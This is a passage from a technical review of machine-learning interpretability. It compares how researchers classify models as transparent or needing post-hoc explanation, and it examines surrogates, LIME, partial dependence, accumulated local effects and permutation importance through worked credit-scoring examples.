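Researchers who favour additive models can reply that the million terms rarely matter in practice. Cheon and colleagues provide some of the broadest evidence for this. They fitted their own type of model, which can represent interactions of any order and allows an exact split, to 35 standard regression tasks with between 5 and 116 inputs. In the median task, single-variable terms accounted for 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairs for 5.7%, and all higher orders together for 0.8%, so curves and surfaces reproduced 99.2% of the variance.

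But terms that account for a small share of the variance can make a large difference to accuracy. When Cheon and colleagues dropped the higher-order terms, prediction error rose by 4.1% in the median task. On four tasks, including the prediction of video transcoding times and computer-game frame rates, it rose to between 3.5 and 21 times its former size. This happens because a very accurate model has little error to begin with. If a model leaves 0.1% of the variance unexplained, dropping terms that account for 0.8% raises the unexplained share to about 0.9%, and the typical error triples.

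In their results for the noise made by an aircraft wing section, the full model had an error of 1.10 decibels. Removing its higher-order terms raised the error to 3.41, while an explainable boosting machine trained from the start with no interactions beyond pairs had an error of 1.55. For this task, training a readable model therefore works better than cutting terms from a complex one.

These shares describe the fitted models more reliably than they describe the processes behind the data. Cheon and colleagues ran tests on artificial functions with known shares, and in most of them the fitted model's shares were within 0.04 of the true values. That is a good result, but 0.04 is five times the median share of the higher orders.

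Other studies of fitted models give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) finds that single-variable and pairwise terms account for more than 80% of the variance on every data set it examines, across four types of model. This threshold is modest, since the product model reaches 67% without its interaction. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) examines a neural network that estimates the share of sunlight that snow reflects, and finds that no pairwise interaction among its four inputs accounts for more than about 3% of the variance. However, measuring pairs cannot rule out interactions among three or four inputs, because these can average out in every pair.

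Biologists have had the same argument about proteins, whose function they can measure directly instead of through a model. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 data sets from experiments that tested many combinations of mutations. Their model added up the effects of the mutations and then passed the total through an S-shaped curve. The separate effects of the mutations explained a median of 91% of the variance, and interactions between pairs explained nearly all of the rest.

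*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply, accepts that low orders explain almost all the variance in some of these data sets, but argues that high-order interactions can still be widespread there and can determine which sequences of mutations evolution can follow. Where many variants in a data set show no measurable function, Park and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of the measurements, but the reply argues that it is often a sign of strong high-order interaction. For example, several mutations might each do nothing alone and produce binding only in combination, as in the product model but with more variables. Part of this dispute is about scale, since the S-shaped curve can account for effects that would otherwise be classed as interactions.

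In an intermediate case, high-order terms exist but are few. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations in a fluorescent protein. They found many high-order interactions, but only a very small fraction of those possible. If trained models are similar, a reader would need only a reliable way to find the few terms that matter.

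An analyst can test whether higher-order interactions matter in a particular model without settling the general question. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) suggests rebuilding the model's predictions from single-variable and pairwise terms alone and checking how much of the variance they reproduce. A result close to 100% would indicate that higher-order terms are negligible on average. Given the results on the four tasks above, the analyst should also check how much the prediction error grows without those terms, and for which cases.

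## Where analysts draw the line between transparent and post-hoc

Testing a fitted model for interactions takes work, so analysts often decide whether it needs post-hoc explanation simply by looking at its family. Decision trees usually count as transparent, for example, and neural networks don't. Other researchers go by the stage at which someone does the explaining, by how long a computer needs to answer questions about the model, or by who is trying to understand it. Four models show where these criteria disagree:

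- A logistic regression has 200 yes/no inputs. It gives a weight to each input and also to 10,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs.
- A forest has three decision trees with one test each. They check a loan applicant for a short credit history, high credit use and missed payments. Each tree votes to refuse an applicant who has the problem it checks for, and the majority decides.
- A Bayesian network describes 100 diseases and symptoms. Its links show which variables depend directly on which others, and it stores the probability of each variable for every combination of the variables it depends on.
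- A language model works out how strongly each of several thousand named concepts applies to a text, then uses a weighted sum of these strengths to choose the next word. Steerling-8B is a real model with a readable concept layer.

### Sorting by family

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In a table of eleven model families, they mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule-based models, additive models and Bayesian models. They mark it as needed for tree ensembles, support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible margin) and three kinds of neural network.

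Analysts treat the levels of transparency as nested within the transparent model families. Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. As a model grows, it loses simulatability first and decomposability next.

In the Bayesian models row of their table, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a network simulatable if its audience can directly understand the variables and the relationships among them. The network is only decomposable if it has so many variables that people have to split the relationships into marginals, which describe one variable or a small group and ignore the rest. They still call a network algorithmically transparent if people can't interpret the relationships even after splitting them and can analyse the network only with mathematical tools.

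Even splitting a network into marginals can hide interactions. Suppose flu and allergy are independent, each affects 10% of people, and people cough exactly when they have at least one of them. The marginal for flu and allergy shows no relationship, because 10% of people have flu whether or not they have an allergy. But among people who cough, 10% of those with an allergy have flu, compared with 100% of those without one. A doctor who read only that marginal would miss this relationship, which matters for diagnosing a cough.

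The network of 100 diseases and symptoms also has readable parts. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 800 probabilities, and a doctor can look up any of them. But the probability of flu given some symptoms depends on all the combinations of values the unobserved variables could take, and 50 such variables have about a million billion combinations. Software can often avoid checking each one, but a doctor who reads the result still hasn't followed the calculation.

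Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table is hard to defend here. It classifies a network that people can analyse only with mathematical tools as needing no post-hoc analysis, but classifies every tree ensemble as needing it, whatever its size. A forest of three one-split trees, for example, might reject any applicant with at least two of three problems. A person can run it by checking for each problem and counting how many are present, so it meets the paper's own definition of simulatability.

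One possible defence is that mathematical analysis gives exact results, while post-hoc methods often only approximate. That might justify the entry for Bayesian models when the exact calculation is feasible, but not the entry for ensembles, because anyone can analyse the small forest exactly by listing its eight possible applicants.

A better defence is that the table describes models as people usually build them. Belle and Papantonis adapted the table in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and kept both entries, but added in a footnote that an ensemble of a few trees could count as transparent. They also accept that post-hoc methods can help explain a model from a transparent family once it becomes complex. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that regression may need post-hoc visualization for non-experts. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly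 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies, such as 3 people in 100.

The table is a reasonable rough guide to typical models. But a lender that used it to approve individual models would accept the regression with 10,000 interaction terms and reject the forest with three tests.

### What algorithmic transparency refers to

Lipton introduced algorithmic transparency as a property of the training procedure. His example is a linear model, for which people understand the shape of the error surface, which is how the training error changes with the weights. With squared error, this surface is a parabola for one weight and a bowl for more, so training has one best solution as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. A lender that retrains its model automatically every month might value this guarantee, even if nobody reads the weights.

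Neural networks lack this guarantee. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is generally no unique best setting. Training can also get stuck. If the starting weights of the one-neuron network for the product model make its total negative for every applicant, it always returns zero. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the error, so the usual training method never changes them.

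That network also shows that a model can have one of Lipton's kinds of transparency without another. A person can work through it by hand in seconds, but there is no guarantee that training will find it. A linear regression whose inputs are anonymous codes has a well-understood training procedure, but a reader cannot interpret its weights.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. They define it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to its output, although they illustrate it with the error surface of a linear model. Belle and Papantonis give nearest neighbours as an example because the procedure is clear, and Billa and colleagues also list it as algorithmically transparent. A basic nearest-neighbour classifier does no training beyond storing past cases, so "algorithmically transparent" can only refer to how it makes predictions.

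In this newer sense, the term excludes very little. A neural network's procedure is also clear, because it multiplies and adds numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that people must be able to explore the model fully by mathematical analysis. This condition might exclude large networks, but they don't specify which analyses count or how long an analysis may take.

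The logistic regression with 10,000 interaction terms does quite well in Lipton's sense because its error surface has no false low points. If some weights separate the training cases perfectly, the best weights grow without limit, but a standard penalty on large weights restores a single solution. The small forest is easy to train because a computer can try every possible split.

For the Bayesian network, the answer depends on what the computer has to learn. If a person has drawn the links and the records are complete, the best-fitting probabilities are the frequencies in the records. Finding the best links is far harder, because even ten variables allow about four billion billion networks. The language model's training has no comparable guarantee, whether or not the model has a readable layer.

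### Sorting by stage of work

Murdoch and colleagues classify the analyst's work before training as model-based interpretability and any work on the trained model as post-hoc. Before training, an analyst can require the model to be sparse, with few nonzero weights, or modular, so that people can interpret a meaningful part of its prediction process by itself. Additive models with pairwise terms are modular, as are probabilistic models with conditional independence that lets people study parts separately.

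Transparent and post-hoc interpretation can both apply to the same model. Murdoch and colleagues describe a dispute over whether Harvard's admissions discriminated against Asian applicants. The university's research office fitted a logistic regression and found a coefficient of −0.418 for being Asian and not from a low-income family (p < 0.001). Harvard's expert later added other variables, and the effect of race was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues class such significance tests as post-hoc because analysts compute them from a fitted model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss such tests as a normal part of using a transparent model.

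The Bayesian network is modular in Murdoch and colleagues' sense because a doctor can study just the few variables that directly affect one symptom. Building a readable concept layer into a language model is also model-based, but examining the layers beneath it after training is post-hoc. Circuit analysis, which traces computations through parts of a trained network, is borderline because it happens after training but aims to show how the model works.

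This division is clear, but it doesn't determine whether a reader will understand the result. Limiting the regression to 10,000 of its 19,900 possible pairs makes it sparser, but each input still appears in 100 pairs on average, so finding the effect of one input means combining about 101 weights.

### Sorting by computational difficulty

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare families by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a decision. Two lenders show what these questions are. One uses the product model, the other uses the sum model, and both refuse anyone with at least one point. An applicant with both a short history and high credit use gets these answers:

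| Question | Product model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|
| How few facts must change to reverse the refusal? | 1 | 2 |
| Does a short history guarantee refusal by itself? | No | Yes |
| How few of the applicant's facts guarantee refusal? | 2 | 1 |
| How many of the two possible applicants with a short history does the lender refuse? | 1 | 2 |

Anyone can answer for a model with two inputs by listing the cases. Barceló and colleagues prove how the difficulty grows with model size. In the next table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means a fast method for every model in the family would also solve a large class of difficult problems, so most computer scientists doubt that one exists. "Harder" means even checking a proposed answer can be hard.

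| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest facts that guarantee the decision | Hard | Easy | Harder |
| Number of cases with a given decision | Easy | Hard | Hard |

A computer can find the fewest changes that would reverse a linear classifier's refusal by ranking the applicant's facts by how strongly each pushes towards refusal, then changing them in that order until the decision flips. This gives the minimum because each fact's effect doesn't depend on the others. For a decision tree, the computer works up from the leaves and records at each test the fewest changes that lead to the opposite decision. Neural networks can imitate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT operations, so questions about them are at least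 as hard as the same questions about such circuits.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Counting is hard for linear classifiers because it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. It is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, and a computer can always approximate the count efficiently, but neither is true for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also find, under further assumptions, that the fewest-changes question is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones, such as networks with 36 layers compared with 6.

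Interactions between pairs of inputs are enough to make it hard, in general, to determine whether a logistic regression ever predicts yes. Suppose 200 people are to be split between two rooms, and 10,000 pairs of them dislike each other. Let each person's input be 0 or 1 according to their room. For persons i and j, the expression xi + xj − 2·xi·xj equals 1 if they are in different rooms and 0 if they share one. A logistic regression can add up this expression over the 10,000 pairs and predict yes when the total reaches 6,000. It then predicts yes for some input exactly when it is possible to separate at least 6,000 of the pairs. Determining whether that is possible is the maximum cut problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. For a regression without interactions, a computer can find out whether it ever predicts yes by picking the best value of each input separately.

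For tree ensembles, the difficulty depends on the number of trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that all these kinds of question are hard for ensembles in general, even if every tree is tiny. But when the number of trees is fixed, only the fewest-facts question remains hard, as it is for a single tree. The others stop being hard because a computer can go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree. The three one-split trees have only 2^3 = 8 combinations.

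Ensembles of linear classifiers are much worse, since two classifiers are enough to make a question computationally hard. Suppose one accepts a case when a total is at least 1,000, the other accepts it when the total is at most 1,000, and the ensemble requires both to accept. Finding a case that the ensemble accepts then means finding numbers on a list that add up to exactly 1,000, which is another standard hard problem.

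Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. Trees with only one split are an exception when the inputs are yes/no. Counting their votes is the same as adding up a weight for each input, so even a thousand of them make a linear classifier.

Other results conflict with the 2019 table, in which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class nearest neighbours and rule-based models as needing no post-hoc analysis. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that the fewest-facts question is as hard for nearest-neighbour classifiers with yes/no inputs and three or more neighbours as it is for neural networks. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves several questions hard for decision lists, a type of rule-based model, as well as for random forests and neural networks. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating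 a probability from observed evidence in a Bayesian network is hard in general.

Small changes to a question can also change its difficulty. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a set of facts that guarantees the decision and contains no unnecessary fact. The problem becomes hard if the facts only have to make the decision probable, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations restricted to realistic cases, where a neural network classifies cases as realistic or not. For many questions, the difficulty then depends mainly on that network, even if the model being explained is simple.

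SHAP is a popular method for scoring each input's contribution to a prediction. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the inputs are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is about as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for linear regression, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but hard for logistic regression, because the conversion to a probability prevents this shortcut. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the difficulty also depends on the variant of the score, and that tree ensembles are easier to score when they average their trees' outputs than when they take a vote.

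Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is based on worst cases, depends on the choice of questions, and isn't a definition of human understanding. It also applies to families whose members can grow without limit, so it can't strictly classify a single regression with 10,000 interaction terms. A solver might answer questions about that regression quickly. A computer can almost instantly find the fewest changes that reverse a decision in a balanced tree of depth 20, but a person would need days to read the whole tree.

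### Opacity relative to a person or a level of description

Writing in 2009 about computer simulations in science, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a particular time. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's own nature makes it impossible to know them all.

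By this definition, a model can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. The three-tree forest is opaque to an applicant who hasn't seen it and becomes transparent as soon as someone explains it. A statistician can read all the weights of the logistic regression in about three hours. If an applicant has 20 of the 200 facts, checking the decision means reading at most 210 weights, and typically about 115. Those might be all the weights relevant to the applicant's complaint, but an auditor who wants to know how the regression treats applicants in general needs to read many more. The language model as a whole is probably opaque, for practical purposes, to people. If it had eight billion parameters, a person would need more than 250 years to read them at one per second.

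Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define explainability relative to an audience, but their table classifies each model the same way for every reader. Humphreys' definition avoids this problem, but it requires people to agree first on which elements are relevant. A doctor might need only the variables that affect one diagnosis, while an engineer who maintains the Bayesian network might need all of them.

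In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency by level of description. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. An applicant may know the forest's rule without knowing that a clerical error added a missed payment to their record. They then have functional transparency but lack run transparency for the decision to refuse them. A doctor might understand a Bayesian network's links without knowing that the software estimates probabilities from random samples and can return slightly different answers each time.

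Neither account replaces a technical test. For example, a readable concept layer gives people some functional knowledge of the language model, but someone still has to test how much of the model's behaviour the layer covers.

### Which disagreements are only verbal

The criteria give these results for the four models:

| Model | 2019 table | Stage of work | Computational difficulty | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
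| Regression with 10,000 interaction terms | Post-hoc analysis not needed | Model-based, but barely readable | Hard in general | Depends on the reader's purpose |
| Three one-split trees | Needed | Model-based | Easy | Transparent after a short explanation |
| Large Bayesian network | Not needed | Model-based (modular) | Hard in general | Parts are clear, but the full calculation seldom is |
| Language model with a concept layer | Needed | Model-based layer, post-hoc study of the rest | Hard below the layer | Opaque in full |

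The dispute over algorithmic transparency is about terminology. Lipton is discussing training and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mostly prediction, so both can be right about the same regression. The disagreement over how to classify significance tests is also about terminology, because everyone agrees on what the statistician calculates. The same is true of most of the disagreement about the small forest. Belle and Papantonis don't deny that people could understand it, but they keep the label for ensembles because real ones are usually large. The label causes practical problems only if a regulator or lender uses it as a rule.

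Analysts disagree about whether a large Bayesian network is transparent. If people must be able to understand a transparent model from its own structure, a network they can analyse only with software is not transparent as a whole, even though its individual probabilities are readable. The same is true of a regression with 10,000 interaction terms. Exempting these models from post-hoc analysis because they belong to a family usually classed as transparent could leave a doctor or an applicant with no usable explanation.

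People also disagree about whether a correct answer from a computer is enough. Someone who wants to know the smallest change that would reverse a refusal may not care how the computer found it, as long as the answer is proved or can be checked independently. On that view, the tree of depth 20 is easy to explain. A judge who must be able to follow the model's reasoning could reasonably disagree. Complexity theory can establish which answers are feasible to compute in general, but experiments are needed to show which ones people can use.

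For the language model, the most important question is whether a concept's strength matches its label, which has to be tested empirically. Suppose the concept layer shows that "legal advice" strongly favoured the next word. A reader can check that claim directly, because comparing two possible next words is a linear problem once the strengths are known. But the strength labelled "legal advice" comes from a large neural network and may also respond to formal language or long sentences. If it does, the explanation still describes the final calculation exactly but is wrong about what triggered the concept.

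## Approximating a complex model with a simpler one or with averages

Analysts who can't read a model can summarise its behaviour instead. They may fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex model's outputs, or average those outputs over many cases to get a curve or a score for each input. Both kinds of summary leave out some of the model's behaviour, often the interactions between inputs.

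### Surrogates for the whole model

To build a global surrogate, an analyst collects a sample of inputs, records the complex model's output for each, and trains a small decision tree or an additive model to predict those outputs. The analyst doesn't need to know the real outcomes, because the surrogate only has to match the model. Analysts often measure the surrogate's fidelity as the share of variance in the model's outputs that it reproduces, ideally on inputs it was not trained on.

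If the analyst queries the product model on all four possible applicants and weights them equally, the best linear surrogate is −0.5 + x1 + x2. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition without its interaction term, and it explains two thirds of the variance. Someone who read only the surrogate would conclude that each fact adds one point, as in the sum model.

A tree with two tests reproduces the product model exactly, but trees approximate sums poorly. A linear surrogate for a model that adds up thirty yes/no facts needs only thirty weights, while an exact tree needs more than a billion leaves because every path has to test every fact. A poor fit may therefore mean only that the surrogate has the wrong form. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count any reduction in a model's complexity as a form of explanation, but admit that the gain in interpretability can be hard to measure.

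Fidelity also depends on the sample, even when the model stays the same. If 40% of applicants have both facts, 40% have neither, 10% have only the first and 10% have only the second, the best linear surrogate explains 83% of the product model's variance. A lender who wants to tell applicants what would happen if they corrected one fact should therefore check the surrogate on applicants who have only one of the two.

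Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, recommend additive surrogates with a flexible curve for each input. They cite Sarah Tan and colleagues, who found that such surrogates represented a model's overall behaviour better than combinations of local explanations did.

### LIME, a surrogate for one case

A simple model that fits badly everywhere may still fit well near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain how a classifier labelled a message, LIME takes these steps:

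1. It represents the message as a list of words that are present or absent, even if the classifier uses less readable inputs. For an image, it uses patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. A small width makes distant copies count for almost nothing.
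5. It picks a fixed number of words with the lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits a linear model to those words by weighted least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the highest-weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation revealed a flaw in the data that was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy.

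The product model illustrates the effect of the width. If the samples for an applicant with both facts are all four combinations of those facts, and D² is the number of changed facts, then each changed fact multiplies a sample's weight by the same number.

| Weight multiplier per changed fact | Linear surrogate | Weighted variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 + x1 + x2 | 67% |
| 1/4 | −1.28 + 1.6·x1 + 1.6·x2 | 89% |
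| 1/100 | −1.96 + 1.98·x1 + 1.98·x2 | 99.5% |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach 2, the number of points the applicant would lose by correcting either fact alone. A reader who adds the coefficients would expect correcting both to lower the score by almost four points, but it can only fall by two. For an applicant with only a short history, the coefficients at the narrowest setting are 0.02 for history and 1.98 for credit use. The local surrogate describes single changes well for both applicants, but it cannot represent the interaction between the facts.

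Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case. The chosen parts may also be unsuitable. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. They suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits its samples, which is useful, but the table shows that an analyst can improve the fit just by shrinking the neighbourhood.

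### Choosing how far to look

A narrow width works for the two credit facts because changing one of them is the smallest possible change. It can fail with continuous inputs, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME's version for tables divides each input's range into bins, by default four that each hold an equal share of the training data. The surrogate's inputs record only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the case. If the width is tiny, every sample with non-negligible weight falls in the same bins as the case, so the surrogate has no differences to fit and becomes a constant. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, also found that the surrogate can degenerate as the width approaches zero, and they redesigned the method to keep it both local and faithful.

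Less extreme widths can also mislead. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other inputs that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the irrelevant inputs coefficients near zero, but gave x1 about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, even though the two matter equally. At a width of 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation while x1 remained.

This happens because each coefficient compares the average output inside the case's bin with the average outside it. If the case is in a middle bin, the samples outside lie on both sides, and at certain widths their average equals the average inside. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. They also prove that, even for a linear function, the surrogate's prediction for the case itself is generally wrong, and they expect worse problems with more complicated functions.

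LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Using more samples reduces it. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for linear functions, the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, and 20 runs on a linear house-price model, with 1,000 samples each, gave similar results.

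But *GLIME* (2023) finds that the coefficients stabilize slowly as samples are added when the width is small, because most samples then get very little weight. LIME chooses at random how many parts to remove, so for a thirty-word message only about one copy in thirty is missing just one word, and most copies hardly resemble the original.

*OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider neighbourhood makes the explanation more stable but worsens the fit, and it chooses a width that balances the two. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) instead samples around the nearby boundary where the classifier's decision changes. On an artificial dataset and four real ones, the resulting surrogates matched the classifier near the case better than LIME's did, even after LIME's width was tuned.

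None of these remedies has settled how to choose the width. *BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but warns that this invites bias. An analyst who picks a width this way selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *BayLIME* also measures how much an explanation changes over a range of widths, which shows readers when the choice matters. But stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since −0.5 + x1 + x2 comes out the same every time and is wrong for every applicant.

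### Partial dependence and the effects it averages away

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. The analyst sets that input to the same value for every case, leaves the other inputs unchanged, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values.

In the product model with equally likely inputs, giving every applicant a long history makes every score 0. Giving every applicant a short history makes half the scores 0 and half 2, so the average is 1. The partial dependence therefore rises by 1, although the real effect is 2 for applicants with high credit use and 0 for the rest. The partial dependence also rises by 1 in the sum model, where the real effect is 1 for every applicant.

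Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw one line per case instead of averaging. For the product model, half the lines are flat and half rise by 2, while for the sum model all of them rise by 1. Lines of different shapes show that the input interacts with another, but not which one.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) uses a decision tree to find that other input. The method tries every possible split of the cases into two groups and measures how much the ICE lines in each group differ in shape from the group's average line. It keeps the split with the smallest differences, then repeats the search within each group. For the product model, the lines within each group agree exactly after a split by credit use, so each group's average is correct for all its members.

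In one simulation, an input's true slope is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other inputs, and each value applies to about a quarter of cases. The average slope is 4, which matches no case and has the wrong sign for about a quarter of them. Splitting the cases by both of those other inputs gives four groups, each with a single slope.

This works well when a few inputs cause most of the differences. But the method finds separate regions for each input, so a reader comparing several inputs has to keep track of several sets of regions. In later work on feature effects, Herbinger and colleagues minimize the interactions of several inputs at once and extend the approach to other kinds of plot. If a model has many strong interactions, however, there are still too many regions for a reader to study.

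### Scoring the strength of an interaction

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic helps analysts decide which pairs of inputs to examine more closely. The analyst shifts the joint partial dependence of two inputs and the partial dependence of each one alone to average zero, then subtracts the two individual ones from the joint one to get the interaction. H² is the sum of squares of the interaction divided by the sum of squares of the joint partial dependence. It equals 1/3 for the product model and 0 for the sum model.

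Because the denominator includes the separate effects, large separate effects can hide an interaction. If a lender adds ten points for a short history, so that the score is 2·x1·x2 + 10·x1, H² falls from 33% to 0.8%. Correcting high credit use still removes two points for applicants with a short history and none for the others. Herbinger and colleagues criticize this sensitivity and propose measuring how much each split reduces the differences between ICE lines. Researchers also haven't agreed on what value of H² counts as strong, so in the later work Herbinger and colleagues add a permutation-based procedure for detecting interactions.

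### Accumulated local effects

Computing a partial dependence plot may also involve running the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose a credit model uses age and years of employment. To find the average score at age 20, the analyst sets everyone's age to 20, even for people who have worked for 40 years. The model's output for this impossible combination may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the average.

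One could instead average only over people who really are about 20, but the average would then include the effects of everything else that goes with being young. In the same way, high credit use inflated the average difference for a short history when the two were correlated.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The analyst divides the range of ages into intervals. A 32-year-old with eight years of employment might fall in the interval from 30 to 35. The analyst runs the model on this person at age 30 and at age 35, keeping the eight years of employment, and records the difference between the two predictions. Averaging these differences within each interval gives the local effect of age, and adding up the averages from the youngest interval onwards gives the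 curve.

All the queries use inputs that closely resemble real people, and taking differences between predictions for the same person removes the effect of employment. The method also needs only two queries per case, rather than one for every point on the curve.

ALE still averages over interactions. Its curve for one input would not show, for example, that a short history matters only when credit use is high, though Apley also defines ALE surfaces for pairs of inputs. ALE also computes different parts of the curve from different people, so if age interacts with other inputs, the whole curve may not describe how anyone's score would change over a lifetime. For a yes/no input, ALE can't take small steps, because the only possible step is from 0 to 1, and that step may produce a combination of inputs that never occurs.

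### Permutation importance

Permutation importance gives each input a single score, the increase in the model's average error when the analyst shuffles that input's column. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead uses the term "model reliance", because the score measures how much a model relies on an input for its accuracy.

Suppose the true outcomes equal the product model's scores, so its error is zero before shuffling. Shuffling the histories changes an applicant's history half the time, and the change matters only if they also have high credit use, as half of applicants do. A quarter of the scores are therefore wrong by 2, so the average squared error is 1/4 × 4 = 1. In the sum model, the score is wrong by 1 half the time, which gives 0.5.

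*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With a perfect model, squared error and independent inputs, an input's permutation importance is twice its total index, a measure from research on simulations that equals the variance of all the terms involving that input. In the product model, each fact has a total index of 0.5, with 0.25 from its own term and 0.25 from the interaction. The two indices add up to 1, although the model's variance is only 0.75, because the interaction counts in full for both facts. So permutation importance includes interactions, but the scores do not show how much of each score comes from interactions.

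Correlated inputs distort the scores because shuffling, like partial dependence, creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. They tested this on generated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks trained on the data, the scores ranked these two inputs above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The scores for linear models kept the correct order, because linear models extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear.

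Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, trained on house prices in Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of about 84. Interaction terms multiply inputs, so combinations that never occur can produce enormous outputs. A random forest averages past outcomes, so its predictions stay within their range, which may be why shuffling distorted its scores much less.

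Their remedy is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict. They convert each input to a bell-shaped scale before shuffling and convert the result back afterwards, which keeps every value within its observed range. This reduced the importance of land zoning from 220 to 0.72, but another of their methods, which replaces the input with an artificial copy that has similar correlations, reduced it only to 54. Both methods' guarantees assume a particular form of dependence between the inputs, so a restricted score can also depend heavily on the method.

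Hooker and Mentch also consider removing or shuffling an input and then training a new model. This avoids querying a model on impossible inputs, but the new model may use the remaining inputs differently, so the result is weaker evidence of how the original model behaves. In their example with hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining.

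Restricting the shuffle or retraining also changes what importance means. In the test with ten inputs, the correct importance of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though its weight stays the same. The lower figure measures only the information that no other input supplies. If an auditor is checking whether a model uses a forbidden input, a near-duplicate of that input could make its score misleadingly small. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or shuffling such pairs together and then retraining.

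### Surrogates of scientific simulations

Engineers and scientists face the same problem with simulations, even though they write the equations or rules themselves instead of training a model. The parts of a simulation can interact so much that they can't work out its overall behaviour by reading the equations or rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) discusses two main types. Equation-based simulations calculate physical processes such as airflow, while agent-based simulations model many individuals who each follow simple rules, for example in an epidemic.

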